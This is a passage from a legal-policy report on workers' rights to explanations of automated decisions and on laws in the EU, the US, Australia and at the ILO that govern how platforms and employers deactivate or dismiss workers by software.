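
The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) is the leading judgment on what an explanation of an automated decision must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told CK only that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score that showed very good credit, although the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to pay.

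The court held that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a way that lets the person understand which of their data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is short and clear enough to meet this standard. A company is also not excused from explaining because its system is complicated.

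The court suggested that one acceptable method may be to tell the person how much the result would have changed with different data. The sentence about two detours in Nadia's notice is an example. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain why the score it sent CK differed from the one that counted against her.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted CK to receive much more, including the formula, her value for each factor and a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year. With those she could have checked the calculation. The EU court instead required an explanation she could understand, and noted that she could check the accuracy of her own data through the general right of access.

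Dun & Bradstreet had argued that further details were a trade secret, and Austrian law generally denied access that would reveal one. The court rejected such a blanket rule. A company that wants to protect a trade secret or another person's data must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The case was about credit, but the same article covers automated decisions about workers, so a platform can't withhold its fraud rules simply by calling them secret.

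The procedure may be too slow to help someone who has lost their income. An Austrian court found in CK's favour in October 2019, and more than five years later she was still trying to get the decision enforced.

### The Dutch draft guidance

In April 2026, the Dutch data protection authority turned these principles into practical advice in a 31-page draft. PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) describes two levels of explanation. A company should always offer a general explanation, usually before it makes any decision, and should also give a specific one to anyone who asks. The specific explanation should cover the data used, the weight of each factor, any intermediate scores and how these led to the result.

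According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), the Dutch data protection authority recommends starting the explanation of an automated decision with a short overview of the decision, the most relevant data and the person's rights, and letting readers click through to the details. In the draft's example of a bad explanation, a company tells a loan applicant, "You scored high on FEAT_1_V.0.1." In the better version, the company says that it rejected the application and that the amount requested mattered most. The draft also advises companies to avoid "may", "could" and "possibly", which an Amsterdam court found too unclear.

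An explanation can reveal discrimination as well as mistakes in the data. The draft cites the case of a Finnish man who asked why software had refused him a loan. He learned that he would have got it if he had been a woman or a native Swedish speaker. The refusal alone gave no sign of this, so a courier who suspected discrimination would need similar information.

Some systems are too complex to explain fully. Companies can estimate how much each factor contributed to a result, or work out which changes would have reversed it. But the draft cites research that found no technique yet explains a decision completely enough for the person affected to check it. A company should therefore establish whether it can explain a system before using it to make automated decisions. A language model's account of its own decision doesn't count as an explanation, since the model can't examine how it produced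 the answer.

The authority planned to publish its final guidance later in 2026, according to the CPDP conference notice *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*.

### Knowing about the rights

Most people in the Netherlands seem to know that they can ask for their data. PPC Land's *Most Dutch people do not know their rights when algorithms decide* (2026) reports that in the Dutch authority's survey of 1,480 residents, 89% knew they could ask what an organisation does with their data, and 81% knew they could have it corrected or deleted. These figures may be too high. The questionnaire also listed an invented right "not to be treated by a computer", and 37% believed it existed, so some people were probably guessing. The survey also relied on a citizens' panel of volunteers, only 15% of whom answered.

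People do not always use these rights. About a fifth of respondents said an organisation had made a decision against them that it could not explain. Of these, 44% complained to the organisation, 5% went to the authority and 39% did not complain. Of those who did not complain, 31% did not know they could and 27% did not know where or how. A notice with an appeal button would help with both problems.

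### The Houston teachers

The best-known American case on secret scores involves public-school teachers in Houston. *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores* (Loewus, 2017) reports that between 2011 and 2016 the school district based a significant part of its teacher evaluations on value-added scores and could dismiss teachers because of them. The software company SAS Institute calculated the scores and kept its algorithms secret, even from the district. Courthouse News Service reports that the district had announced a goal of dismissing 85% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

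According to Midpage's case summary, teachers received summary reports and lists of the pupils linked to them, but not the algorithms or the full data on other teachers. A teacher could check that the right pupils were on her list, but she could not recalculate her score without the missing data, because a value-added score depends on how other teachers' pupils perform.

Seven teachers and their union sued. Their strongest argument came from the Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids a state to take a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law. If a teacher has a legal right to keep her job, the job counts as a form of property, so before taking it away the district must tell her the evidence in enough detail for her to show that it is wrong.

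In the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), Judge Stephen Smith of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas accepted that employers may want to measure performance, but saw a conflict between due process and the secrecy of commercial algorithms. He wrote, in a passage quoted by the AI Incident Database, that a score could be wrong because of anything from a data-entry mistake to a fault in the code. Without access to the calculation, neither a teacher nor the school district could find such a mistake. He therefore refused to dismiss the due process claim.

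That decision allowed the claim to go to trial but did not finally determine that the district had broken the law. The two sides settled in October 2017. The district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores as long as teachers could not independently test or challenge the scores, according to the union's statement in *Good News VAM Is Dead in Houston* (Ravitch, 2017). It also agreed to pay $237,000 in legal costs and set up a panel with teachers to discuss evaluation, the union federation AFT reported. The agreement didn't require SAS to publish anything, so the formula could stay secret as long as the district didn't use it to dismiss teachers.

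This reasoning does not help Nadia or Owen, because the Fourteenth Amendment restricts states and public bodies such as school districts, not private companies. An American warehouse can therefore dismiss Owen over a secret score without raising a constitutional question. Even public employees usually need a legal claim to the job, such as tenure or a fixed-term contract, to be protected, so those employed at will may not be.

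### What access requests have produced

Four British drivers spent almost a year asking Uber for their GPS records and total time on the platform, with little success, according to Responsible Data's *Data Protection Stories*. They wanted to calculate their hourly pay for claims to the minimum wage and holiday pay. After they threatened legal action in March 2019, Uber sent a large set of data that April, but the drivers said it was incomplete (TaxiPoint, 2019). A year later, the drivers' union still complained that Uber supplied little or no data in a form that drivers could transfer elsewhere (Fortune, 2020).

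James Farrar, one of the four, founded Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit organisation that requests data on workers' behalf. In eight months it handled more than 500 requests to Amazon Flex, Bolt, Deliveroo, Free Now, Just Eat, Ola and Uber, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NGO Worker Info Exchange publishes new report on data driven exploitation*. Each worker signs a mandate and proves their identity through an outside service. Worker Info Exchange told European regulators that most gig companies still refused requests made this way, and that Uber contacted the workers directly. A company has good reason to check that a stranger isn't collecting a driver's location history, but refusing all representatives leaves workers to interpret complicated files alone.

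Some requests have produced detailed records. Worker Info Exchange has helped hundreds of Uber drivers obtain their data, and 258 of them gave researchers records of more than 1.5 million trips, enough to study how their pay had changed.

Scores seem harder for drivers to obtain than trip records. According to Worker Info Exchange, a British employment tribunal found that Bolt used a driver score to favour some drivers when allocating work, yet Bolt did not supply that score in response to any of the organisation's requests. The Dutch draft treats a score that a company calculates about someone as personal data, which the person can request. A driver who receives records of every trip but no score can use those records in an appeal, but does not know how the company evaluated them.

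Even incomplete data can show that a review was poor. Deliveroo dismissed a courier for taking too long on his journeys. His data contained three flagged rides, and on one of them he had reached the restaurant within seconds, which the human reviewer apparently missed. Worker Info Exchange infers that three flags triggered the dismissal, though Deliveroo may have had other evidence. The courier could not have challenged the flag on that ride without seeing the record.

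*Confronting algorithmic management using subject access requests* (Perrig, 2023), a small study, used food couriers' data to investigate how platforms manage them. Of the ten couriers who heard about the right to request their data, six made a request, and four received the data and agreed to share it. A researcher encouraged these couriers, so those acting on their own would probably have less success.

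Regulators and courts can force companies to cooperate. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €10 million in 2023, partly for obstructing drivers' access requests, though PPC Land reports that Uber was still contesting the fine in August 2026. In April 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered the social network X to give a user full access to his data (Kathmann and Dassen, 2026, *Vragen van de leden Kathmann (GroenLinks-PvdA) en Dassen (Volt)*). The user was not a worker, but drivers rely on the same article of the GDPR.

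### Why platforms withhold details

Platforms' main argument, which Uber made in Amsterdam, is that disclosing details helps fraudsters. This argument is strongest for exact thresholds, such as the two detours in Nadia's notice. She could still answer the accusation if the notice left out the threshold, because she would have the dates and routes.

The argument is weaker for the facts of a driver's own case, because a driver who faked a trip already knows that he did. Disclosure would still show him which of his fake trips the software caught, and an organised group could compare notices to work out the rules. That risk may justify withholding some signals, such as how the software links several accounts to one phone, but it hardly justifies hiding the date of a suspicious trip from the driver.

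The Dutch draft would similarly let a company limit an explanation because of a real trade secret or a specific, demonstrable risk of manipulation, but not because of a general worry. The company must still explain as much as it can, tell the person that it has left something out and why, and mention the right to complain to the authority or go to court.

Protecting customers is a more serious reason for withholding data. A driver may know where a passenger lives, and Uber has objected to showing drivers the reports of abuse that passengers have made against them. Under the GDPR, a worker's right to a copy of the data must not harm the rights of others, including passengers. Removing the passenger's name may not be enough, because the driver can often recognise someone from the time of the trip or the details of the complaint.

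How much a platform discloses should depend on the accusation. If a passenger reports a driver for using her phone at the wheel, the platform could tell her the day and the alleged behaviour. If she carried 15 passengers that day, she could save all of that day's dashcam video without knowing which of them complained. Lyft did not tell Amie Campbell when she had allegedly used her phone.

An accusation of assault is harder to handle, because any description detailed enough for the driver to answer will probably identify the passenger. The platform could suspend the driver and ask him for an account of every trip that day before revealing the allegation. An independent person could then compare the driver's and passenger's accounts with the route data. But if the platform wants to remove the driver permanently, it eventually has to tell him what he is accused of, or he cannot offer evidence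 that he didn't do it.

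## Laws on removing platform workers

Once Nadia knows why a platform removed her, her options depend largely on where she works. Since 2023, Seattle, New York City, Australia, the EU and the ILO have adopted rules specifically on removing platform workers. Some limit why a platform may remove someone, while others mainly regulate how it decides.

| | Seattle | New York City (Local Law 52) | Australia | EU directive | ILO convention |
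|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Couriers and many other app workers, but not ride-hailing drivers | Drivers for large ride-hailing companies | Workers with six months' regular platform work and earnings below a limit | Platform workers, including most of the self-employed | Platform workers of any status, though countries may exclude limited groups |
| Allowed reasons | Breach of a policy related to safety and efficiency | Just cause or a genuine economic reason | A valid reason | Left to national law | Any that are not discriminatory or otherwise unlawful |
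| Notice | 14 days, except for serious misconduct | 14 days, except for serious misconduct | A warning and a chance to respond, except for serious misconduct | Written reasons by the day the decision takes effect | Written explanation on request |
| Who reviews | The company, then a court | The city | The Fair Work Commission | The platform, then national courts | The platform, "as appropriate" |
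| Remedy | Lawsuit by the worker, fines by the city | Reinstatement | Reinstatement and lost earnings | Correction or compensation | Left to national law |
| In force in December 2026 | Yes, but the city cannot yet enforce all of it | No, a court has blocked it | Yes | Only where countries have passed laws | No |

### Seattle's ordinance

Seattle passed its App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance in August 2023, and it took effect on 1 January 2025. It applies to companies with at least 250 app workers worldwide, according to *Ninth Circuit Upholds Seattle’s App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance*, a post on the legal blog The Race to the Bottom. It protects Uber Eats couriers and Instacart shoppers but not ride-hailing drivers such as Nadia, who come under Washington State law instead. Under the ordinance, a temporary block counts as a deactivation.

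The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reprinted the central part of the ordinance in *Uber Technologies, Inc. v. City of Seattle* (2026). Before deactivating a worker, a company must normally meet six conditions:

1. It must give the worker a written policy that is specific enough to show how to avoid breaking it.
2. The policy must be reasonably related to the company's safe and efficient operations.
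3. The company must investigate fairly and objectively.
4. It must show that the worker more likely than not broke the policy.
5. It must apply the rule and the penalty consistently.
6. The penalty must fit the offence and take account of mitigating circumstances, such as the worker's past record.

The ordinance also lists eight kinds of unreasonable policy. For example, a company may not deactivate workers because of the hours they work, the offers they decline or what they tell journalists about their pay. It may not deactivate them because of a background check or driving record unless another law requires it or the record shows serious misconduct. It also may not deactivate someone based solely on a figure calculated from customers' ratings. A courier with a low average could still lose her account if the company also read customers' comments and found that she often left food at the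 wrong address.

The standard of proof would stop a company from acting on weak fraud flags. In the earlier fraud example, only 31% of the workers the software flagged had cheated, so the company could not show that a flagged worker had more likely than not cheated. After a careful review, the share rose to 67%, which would meet the standard, although about a third of the workers removed would still be innocent.

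In Seattle, the company must give 14 days' notice before removing a worker and must hand over the records it relied on. The worker then has 90 days to appeal, and the company normally has 14 days to answer, according to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' leaflet *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights*. As with appeals under California's Proposition 22, the worker must first appeal to the company. A courier who gets notice on 1 March and appeals the same day should have an answer by 15 March, about when she would lose access. If she appeals on 1 April, she may spend a month without work before getting an answer. If she misses the 90-day deadline, she can no longer appeal, complain to the city or sue.

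These protections are weaker for what the ordinance calls egregious misconduct. A company may block the worker immediately and finish its investigation afterwards, normally within 14 days. The category includes violence, threats, fraud, failing to keep a valid driving licence, and more than three minor traffic violations or at-fault collisions in three years. Uber's definition of fraud in New York includes straying from the suggested route. If a company in Seattle used a similar definition, a courier who took a detour could lose two weeks' income before anyone checked the route. She could still argue that a detour is not fraud, because the ordinance requires economic harm to be intentional.

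Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance* explains that until June 2027, city staff can check whether a company gave notice, shared records and followed the required steps, but not whether it had a permissible reason. To challenge the reason, a worker has to appeal to the company and then sue. This is a serious gap for a courier who has just lost her income and may not be able to pay a lawyer.

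The early results are modest. Between January 2025 and March 2026, 249 workers asked the Seattle Office of Labor Standards about the law. The office helped more than 30 workers get their accounts back and in more than 20 cases made companies repeat the deactivation process, according to its *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance Stands Against a Challenge by Uber* (2026). These figures do not give a success rate, because some of the 249 may only have wanted information. They also leave out workers who appealed to a company without contacting the city, and any workers a company kept on because of the law.

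In a statement reported by Legal Newsline, Uber said the ordinance keeps problematic couriers on the platform longer and has harmed thousands of orders. Some harm is likely, since any rule that delays removals will also delay justified ones. Judging its size would require knowing how many orders Uber delivered in Seattle and how often they went wrong before 2025.

### The Ninth Circuit's ruling

Uber sued in December 2024, less than two weeks before the ordinance took effect, and Instacart joined it. They challenged the duty to write a policy and the requirement that it be reasonably related to safe and efficient operations, but not the ban on unwarranted deactivations. Their main argument relied on the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which limits the government's power to make people say things. They also argued that the requirement was too vague to follow.

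A district judge refused to block the ordinance while the case continued, and the Ninth Circuit upheld that refusal by two votes to one on 4 March 2026. Judge Richard Clifton, writing for the majority, held that the ordinance regulates conduct (the removal of workers) and affects speech only incidentally. He compared it to a ban on race discrimination, which regulates hiring even though it forces an employer to take down a sign reading "White Applicants Only".

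The majority added that the companies would lose even if the ordinance did regulate speech. A policy on deactivation would be commercial speech, and the government may require a business to disclose facts if the disclosure is uncontroversial, serves a substantial public interest and is not too burdensome. The judges thought a company could comply with a single web page, where it could also tell workers that it disagreed with the city's rules.

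Judge Mark Bennett dissented in part. He thought that writing a policy is plainly speech, and that this policy would contain opinions as well as facts because a company has to decide how to balance safety against efficiency. A rule that pushes couriers to deliver faster may make them less safe, and people disagree about the right balance. He also pointed out that Seattle could already fine companies over their written policies but could not fine them for unwarranted deactivations until June 2027. He thought this showed that the duty to write a policy was more than a side effect of regulating deactivations. The majority replied that workers could already sue over unwarranted deactivations and that the delay affected only the city's fines.

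Bennett also saw a gap in the ordinance. As he read it, it forbids a company from having an unreasonable policy or removing a worker without following its policy, but does not directly forbid removal for an unreasonable reason. The gap may matter little in practice, because a company has to show that the worker broke its policy, and the policy has to be reasonable. Bennett wanted the district judge to reconsider the request to block the ordinance, this time treating it as a regulation of speech, but he did not conclude that it was unconstitutional.

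All three judges rejected the vagueness argument. The majority noted that laws often use the word "reasonable" and that the ordinance's examples make it clearer. Companies may think ratings are relevant to safety, but they can still understand a rule against relying on ratings alone.

In explaining that rule, the majority distinguished couriers from ride-hailing drivers because passengers see how their driver behaves on the road, while meal customers usually don't see how their courier does. To extend the rule to drivers like Nadia, a city would therefore need a different justification, such as evidence that passengers' ratings are biased or vary too much by chance.

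The ruling decided only whether to block the ordinance while the case proceeds, so the companies can still argue their claims in full. They also asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, and the city opposed that request in June 2026, according to Law360's *Seattle Fights Uber, Instacart Bid To Undo 9th Circ. Gig Ruling*.

### New York's Local Law 52

New York City tried to give ride-hailing drivers stronger protection than Seattle gives couriers. Under Local Law 52 of 2026, large companies such as Uber and Lyft could remove a driver only for just cause or a "bona fide economic reason". Insurance Journal's *Uber Sues New York City Over ‘Reckless’ Driver Protection Law* (2026) reports that the law would allow removals for fraud, account sharing and egregious misconduct such as violence, sexual harassment or discrimination. The City Council passed it in January by 46 votes to 5, overriding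 a veto by then-mayor Eric Adams, who had objected that it would create an expensive new bureaucracy.

A driver could ask the city to investigate a removal. The law would presume the removal wrongful, so the company would have to prove it was justified. Uber called this a "kangaroo court", Quartz reported. However, an employer normally has the burden of proof under a just-cause rule. This is practical because Uber holds the route data, the complaint and its own reviewers' notes, while the driver may have only his memory of the trip.

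The law would also apply to past removals. Uber told the court that more than 12,000 drivers it had removed in New York since July 2019 could ask for their accounts back. Some could win just because they had not received 14 days' notice, which no law required at the time. The company argued that it could not fairly defend old decisions whose records it had not expected to need. This objection is reasonable, especially for a safety complaint from 2019 whose witnesses may be hard to find. But some of those drivers may have lost their accounts by mistake, and without this provision they would have no new way to prove it.

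The law was due to take effect on 28 July 2026. A week earlier, Judge Gregory Woods of the federal district court in Manhattan issued a preliminary injunction, which stops the city from enforcing the law while the lawsuits continue. He wrote that the companies would probably show that the law "protects a narrow class of drivers" rather than serving a broader social or economic interest (quoted in Wiessner, 2026, *Uber, Lyft Win Court Block on NYC Law Requiring Notice Before Firing*).

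His reasoning relied on the Contracts Clause of the US Constitution, which forbids states, and therefore cities, from passing laws that impair contracts. Courts do not apply the clause literally, because almost every economic regulation affects some contract. They usually ask whether the law substantially impairs existing contracts and, if so, whether it is an appropriate and reasonable way to serve a significant public purpose.

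Uber and Lyft objected that the law would take away their contractual right to dismiss drivers at any time, according to *Ride-hailing platforms block NYC’s new driver deactivation protections* (Stephens, 2026). *Judge Grants Injunction To Uber, Lyft In Dispute Over New York Deactivation* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that Woods found they would probably succeed in showing a substantial impairment. As for the law's purpose, he thought it would help only a small fraction of drivers while interfering with the companies' efforts to keep their platforms safe.

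The finding that few drivers would benefit from a just-cause rule is open to dispute, because the rule also protects drivers who are never removed, much as insurance protects people who never make a claim. Uber's own figures suggest that few drivers permanently lose their accounts in any one year. But any driver deciding whether to borrow money for a car, for example, would know that a single false complaint was less likely to end her income.

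### Why the two challenges ended differently

The companies won in New York with a Contracts Clause argument, which the Ninth Circuit did not consider in the Seattle case. The Ninth Circuit rejected the speech claim largely because Seattle's ordinance regulates a business agreement between a company and a worker. A Contracts Clause challenge requires a company to show interference with an existing agreement, so the Seattle ruling doesn't establish that the ordinance would survive one. Woods's finding about contracts also doesn't establish that a duty to tell drivers the rules violates free speech.

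Seattle's ordinance lets a company write its own deactivation policy within limits, and it covers only deactivations since January 2025. New York's law would have imposed a general just-cause rule and reopened seven years of past decisions. Reopening those decisions probably made the law harder to defend as a reasonable change to existing contracts, but even a just-cause rule limited to future removals would have taken away companies' right to dismiss workers at any time.

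A city could reduce the constitutional risk by applying a new law only to contracts that drivers sign after it takes effect, because the Contracts Clause protects existing contracts. But this would leave current drivers without the law's protection, possibly for years.

The New York dispute is now before the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. In September 2026, a group of unions and workers' rights advocates asked the court to lift the injunction, according to Law360's *Unions Urge 2nd Circ. To Back Reviving Uber, Lyft Driver Law*. About a week before Woods's decision, the same court had refused to block a New York City law on rental brokers' fees, which opponents had also challenged under the Contracts Clause. It found that the city had legitimate interests in passing that law, according to Law360's *2nd Circ. Backs NYC Law Blocking Broker Fees For Tenants*. The ruling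 supports the city's case, but perhaps only to a limited extent, because the law on brokers' fees affects a large share of tenants, while Woods thought Local Law 52 would benefit few drivers.

New York has a separate just-cause law for food couriers, enacted in December 2025. According to The Race to the Bottom, it requires a written reason and, in most cases, 14 days' notice, and couriers can eventually appeal to independent arbitration. Woods's injunction concerned only the law on ride-hailing drivers, but a similar Contracts Clause argument could be made against the courier law because it also limits a platform's freedom to end existing agreements.

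### Australia's unfair deactivation claims

Australia lets some platform workers challenge removals made since 26 February 2025 at the Fair Work Commission, the national tribunal that also handles unfair dismissals. According to *Deactivation Disputes Enter a New Era* (2025), a summary by the law firm HR Legal, a worker must have worked through the platform regularly for at least six months and earn less than a set limit (A$183,100 in 2025). The worker must also meet at least two of three conditions: low bargaining power, pay no better than an employee's, and little control over the work.

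Platforms must follow a code of procedure. They need a valid reason to remove a worker, and must normally give a warning and allow a response first. *Greater protections introduced for gig economy workers*, by Stayner, reports that the notice must be in writing and in a language the worker can understand, and that the worker must be able to speak to a person, not just an automated system. A platform may skip the warning for serious misconduct. If the commission finds a removal unfair, it can order the platform to restore the account and make up lost earnings.

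The first decisions clarified who can bring a claim. Priyansh Singh Panwar, an Uber Eats courier, lost because a nine-week gap had broken his six months of regular work. He had spent many hours logged in to the app, but the commission counted only the time he spent delivering. This could exclude couriers who wait a long time for each order, even though the platform benefits from having them available.

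The six-month rule also excludes new workers. A platform may have good reason to remove a bad recruit quickly, and ordinary unfair-dismissal laws often have a similar qualifying period. But new workers are the most likely to fall below a rating threshold by chance.

Mian Abu Bakar had worked as an Uber driver and an Uber Eats courier. Uber argued that neither job by itself met the six-month requirement. The commission decided that his continuous work through the Uber platform mattered more than the type of work, and found that he qualified. It later revoked the decision at the request of both sides, because it was unclear whether the company he had named or Uber's American parent operated the app. If he had named the wrong company, the commission might have been unable to order a remedy. Workers with good cases may therefore struggle to find out which company to bring them against.

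In another case, involving Musharaf Waheed, the commission decided to largely follow its approach to unfair dismissal, because the two sets of rules use similar wording. Workers and platforms can therefore consult a large body of earlier decisions.

Hasnain Ali lost his Uber courier account because his customer satisfaction rating fell below the 85% minimum. The commission found the removal fair. Uber had given him notice, warnings, a preliminary deactivation notice and a final one, as the code required. In Seattle, a company could not have removed him for the rating alone, even after repeated warnings.

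Warnings can make removal by chance less likely if the platform waits for new ratings before acting. Suppose that 90% of a courier's customers are satisfied in the long run and the platform looks at 100 ratings at a time. The courier has about a 4% chance of falling below 85% in any one set. If the platform warns him and removes him only if he falls below 85% again on the next 100, the chance of removal drops to about one in 600. But if the platform sends three warnings about the same set of ratings, the chance stays at about 4%.

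These four decisions are too few to show how often workers win. They also leave out cases that the two sides settled or that workers abandoned.

### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive presumes that a worker is an employee if the platform controls the work, unless the platform proves otherwise. Articles 7 to 11 also regulate the software that platforms use to manage workers. These rules generally apply to the self-employed too, so Nadia would not first have to prove that she was an employee to rely on them.

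| Article | Main rules | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Bans platforms from processing certain data, including private conversations, workers' emotional states and data from outside work | A platform could not track a courier after her shift, as Foodinho did |
| 8 | Requires platforms to assess the risks to workers' data and ask workers for their views | Couriers could point out that GPS often fails near a certain station |
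| 9 | Requires platforms to explain their monitoring and decision-making systems, including the grounds for blocking accounts | Nadia would learn by her first day that detours can count against her |
| 10 | Requires a person to decide on any restriction, suspension or termination, and platforms to evaluate their systems at least every two years | Software could flag Nadia's trips but not block her |
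| 11 | Gives workers written reasons, a contact person and the right to a review | Nadia could explain the closed bridge and get an answer within two weeks |

Article 7 bans platforms from identifying a worker by searching a database of many people's faces, but it still allows selfie checks that compare a worker's selfie with that worker's own stored photo. If the photos do not match, Article 10 appears to require a person to decide whether to block the account.

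Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 10 has no contract exception for removals, and it covers temporary as well as permanent suspensions. A platform that detects a stolen account at night would therefore need someone on duty to block it. This could delay urgent decisions, but paying night staff is less of a burden for a large platform than losing income to a mistaken suspension is for a driver.

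The directive requires platforms to employ enough people to oversee their systems, and to give them the training and authority to override the software. It also protects them from dismissal or other punishment for doing so, which addresses one reason why reviewers approve decisions they doubt. But it sets no minimum time for reviewing a case, so a platform could still give each reviewer hundreds of cases a day. A court or regulator would have to decide whether that was genuine oversight.

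The rule on human decisions also covers any other decision that harms a worker as much as a suspension would. It is uncertain whether this includes a lower place in a ranking. Simet and Bacciarelli recount that in 2020 a court in Bologna found that Deliveroo's system had unlawfully reduced couriers' access to shifts after they missed work, even when they had been ill or on strike. A courier who could no longer book any shifts would have a strong argument that this was equivalent to a suspension. The argument would be much weaker for a freelancer whose invitations fell by a tenth.

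Under Article 11, the platform must give written reasons by the day a restriction, suspension or termination takes effect. This duty applies whether software made the decision or only supported it, so adding a genuine human reviewer does not remove the worker's right to an explanation, as it could under the Amsterdam rulings. The worker can then ask for a review, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay compensation. Article 11 does not apply to some self-employed people whom the EU's rules on online marketplaces already protect.

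Neither article sets out which reasons justify removing a worker. If a trained employee looks at Nadia's average of 4.58, confirms that it is below 4.6 and removes her, the platform may have complied with both. She would need to find another rule to challenge the decision. The presumption of employment could help, because as an employee she might be able to use national law on unfair dismissal. For a worker who really is self-employed, the directive guarantees a human decision and a reasoned answer, but it does not require the platform to have a just cause for the removal.

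### National laws after the deadline

An EU directive sets out what national laws must achieve, and each member state must then pass its own law. Twenty-three of the 27 member states missed the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to the EUobserver article *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026).

A day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted three countries that had adopted the required laws: Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) reports that four countries met the deadline. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which the article lists among its topics alongside the other three. About half of the 24 countries that Simet and Bacciarelli counted as late were debating legislation. Eight, including Germany and Denmark, had not published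 a draft. France was still drafting its law, and its labour minister had already said it would be late. *Polska zmaga się z unijną dyrektywą o pracy platformowej* (Kowalik, 2026) reports that Poland had published a draft by early November, after many months of waiting.

The delay matters because workers generally cannot enforce a directive itself against a private company, so a courier in Berlin cannot sue a platform simply for breaking Article 10. German courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive where they can, but they cannot create a procedure that German law lacks. For now, the courier has to rely on the GDPR and, if she counts as an employee, on German employment law.

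The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reports that on the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged governments to put the directive into law "swiftly, fully and effectively". If they do not, the Commission can take them to the EU's Court of Justice, which can impose fines. Simet and Bacciarelli give two examples from 2025. Germany had to pay €34 million for its delay in protecting whistle-blowers, and Spain €6.8 million plus €19,700 a day for its delay over rules on parental and carers' leave. Fines may speed up legislation, but the money does not go to the workers who lost their accounts in the meantime.

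Stawiska reports that unions fear some countries will use the new legislation to weaken existing labour laws. The directive's effect will also depend heavily on details it leaves to governments, such as which authority checks that a person really made the decision and what penalty a platform faces if nobody did.

### ILO Convention 193

The ILO adopted its Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention on 12 June 2026. It could cover workers in countries with no law on deactivation, but its requirements are looser than the EU's. Articles 13, 15 and 17 contain the main rules on automated management and removal.

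Article 13 requires platforms to tell workers, before they start, about automated systems that monitor or evaluate them or make decisions about their work. Platforms must also explain how far these systems affect working conditions and access to work. The article does not mention the weight of each factor or the grounds for closing an account, so a fairly general description might meet the requirement.

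Article 15 covers decisions generated by automated systems. A worker who asks must get a written explanation of any significant decision that harms their working arrangements and access to work. The worker must also have access to "a review of decisions, as appropriate" if the platform withholds pay, suspends or deactivates their account, or ends their engagement.

The words "as appropriate" give governments considerable freedom. One government might require a review of every deactivation but let its form vary, with a short check for an expired licence and interviews for an accusation of assault. Another might exempt some removals from review, such as suspensions of less than a week. The wording seems to allow both. The article also requires governments to take a worker's employment status into account, which could justify weaker rights for the self-employed.

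It is also unclear who must carry out the review. Article 15 requires platforms to have "appropriate human involvement" but, unlike the EU directive, does not require a person to make the original decision. A government could accept a system in which software deactivates Nadia and a person gets involved only if she asks. The platform has no fixed deadline but must act "without unreasonable delay", which might mean two days in one country and two months in another.

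A platform might also avoid Article 15 by arguing that a person, not the software, made the decision. The article covers decisions "generated by" an automated system but does not mention decisions that software only supported. If a reviewer approved a fraud flag after a quick look, the platform could claim that the worker had no right to an explanation. A national law could prevent this by covering both kinds of decision.

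Article 17 bans removing workers for discriminatory or otherwise unlawful reasons, so its effect depends on what a country's law already forbids. It adds very little if the law allows platforms to remove contractors for any reason that isn't discriminatory. Where the law requires just cause, a removal without good reason is unlawful, so Article 17 bans it too.

Other articles affect how useful these rights would be. Article 16 gives workers the right to ask for their personal data and have it corrected, and Article 21 requires accessible ways to settle disputes and effective remedies. But Article 24 requires governments to protect platforms' commercially sensitive information, and companies could cite this protection when they refuse to explain a score. Article 2 lets a government exclude limited categories of platforms or workers if including them would cause substantial special problems,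 but the government must first consult workers' and employers' organisations, and it must give its reasons.

The convention binds only countries that ratify it. It will come into force 12 months after the ILO has registered two ratifications, which cannot be before June 2027. On 1 December 2026 Simet and Bacciarelli were still urging governments to ratify it. Even after ratification, a driver would normally rely on the national law that puts the convention into effect, so her rights would depend on how her government interpreted "as appropriate".

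## Laws on disciplining and dismissing employees by software

Laws on platform work give Owen little protection because he is an ordinary employee. If he works in California, a new state law will restrict how his employer can use software to discipline or dismiss him. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), a press release from the office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes it as the first such law in the United States. Until the act takes effect, and in most other places, Owen depends on more general laws about quotas, dismissal, discrimination and personal data.

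### What SB 947 requires

The enacted text, reprinted in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), applies to "automated decision systems". These are processes derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence that produce a simplified result, such as a score or recommendation. The result must assist or replace human judgement and materially affect people. The definition excludes calculators, databases and tools that manage identity and access. The law covers employers of any size, including companies, cities and school districts.

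An employer's duties depend on how much it relied on the software to discipline or dismiss someone:

- It may not rely solely on software.
- If it relies primarily on software, a person must corroborate the decision, and the employer must notify the employee.
- If the software played a smaller part, neither duty applies.

The law does not define "solely" or "primarily". The reviewer can corroborate a decision with evidence such as managers' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work or witness interviews. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the software's output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.

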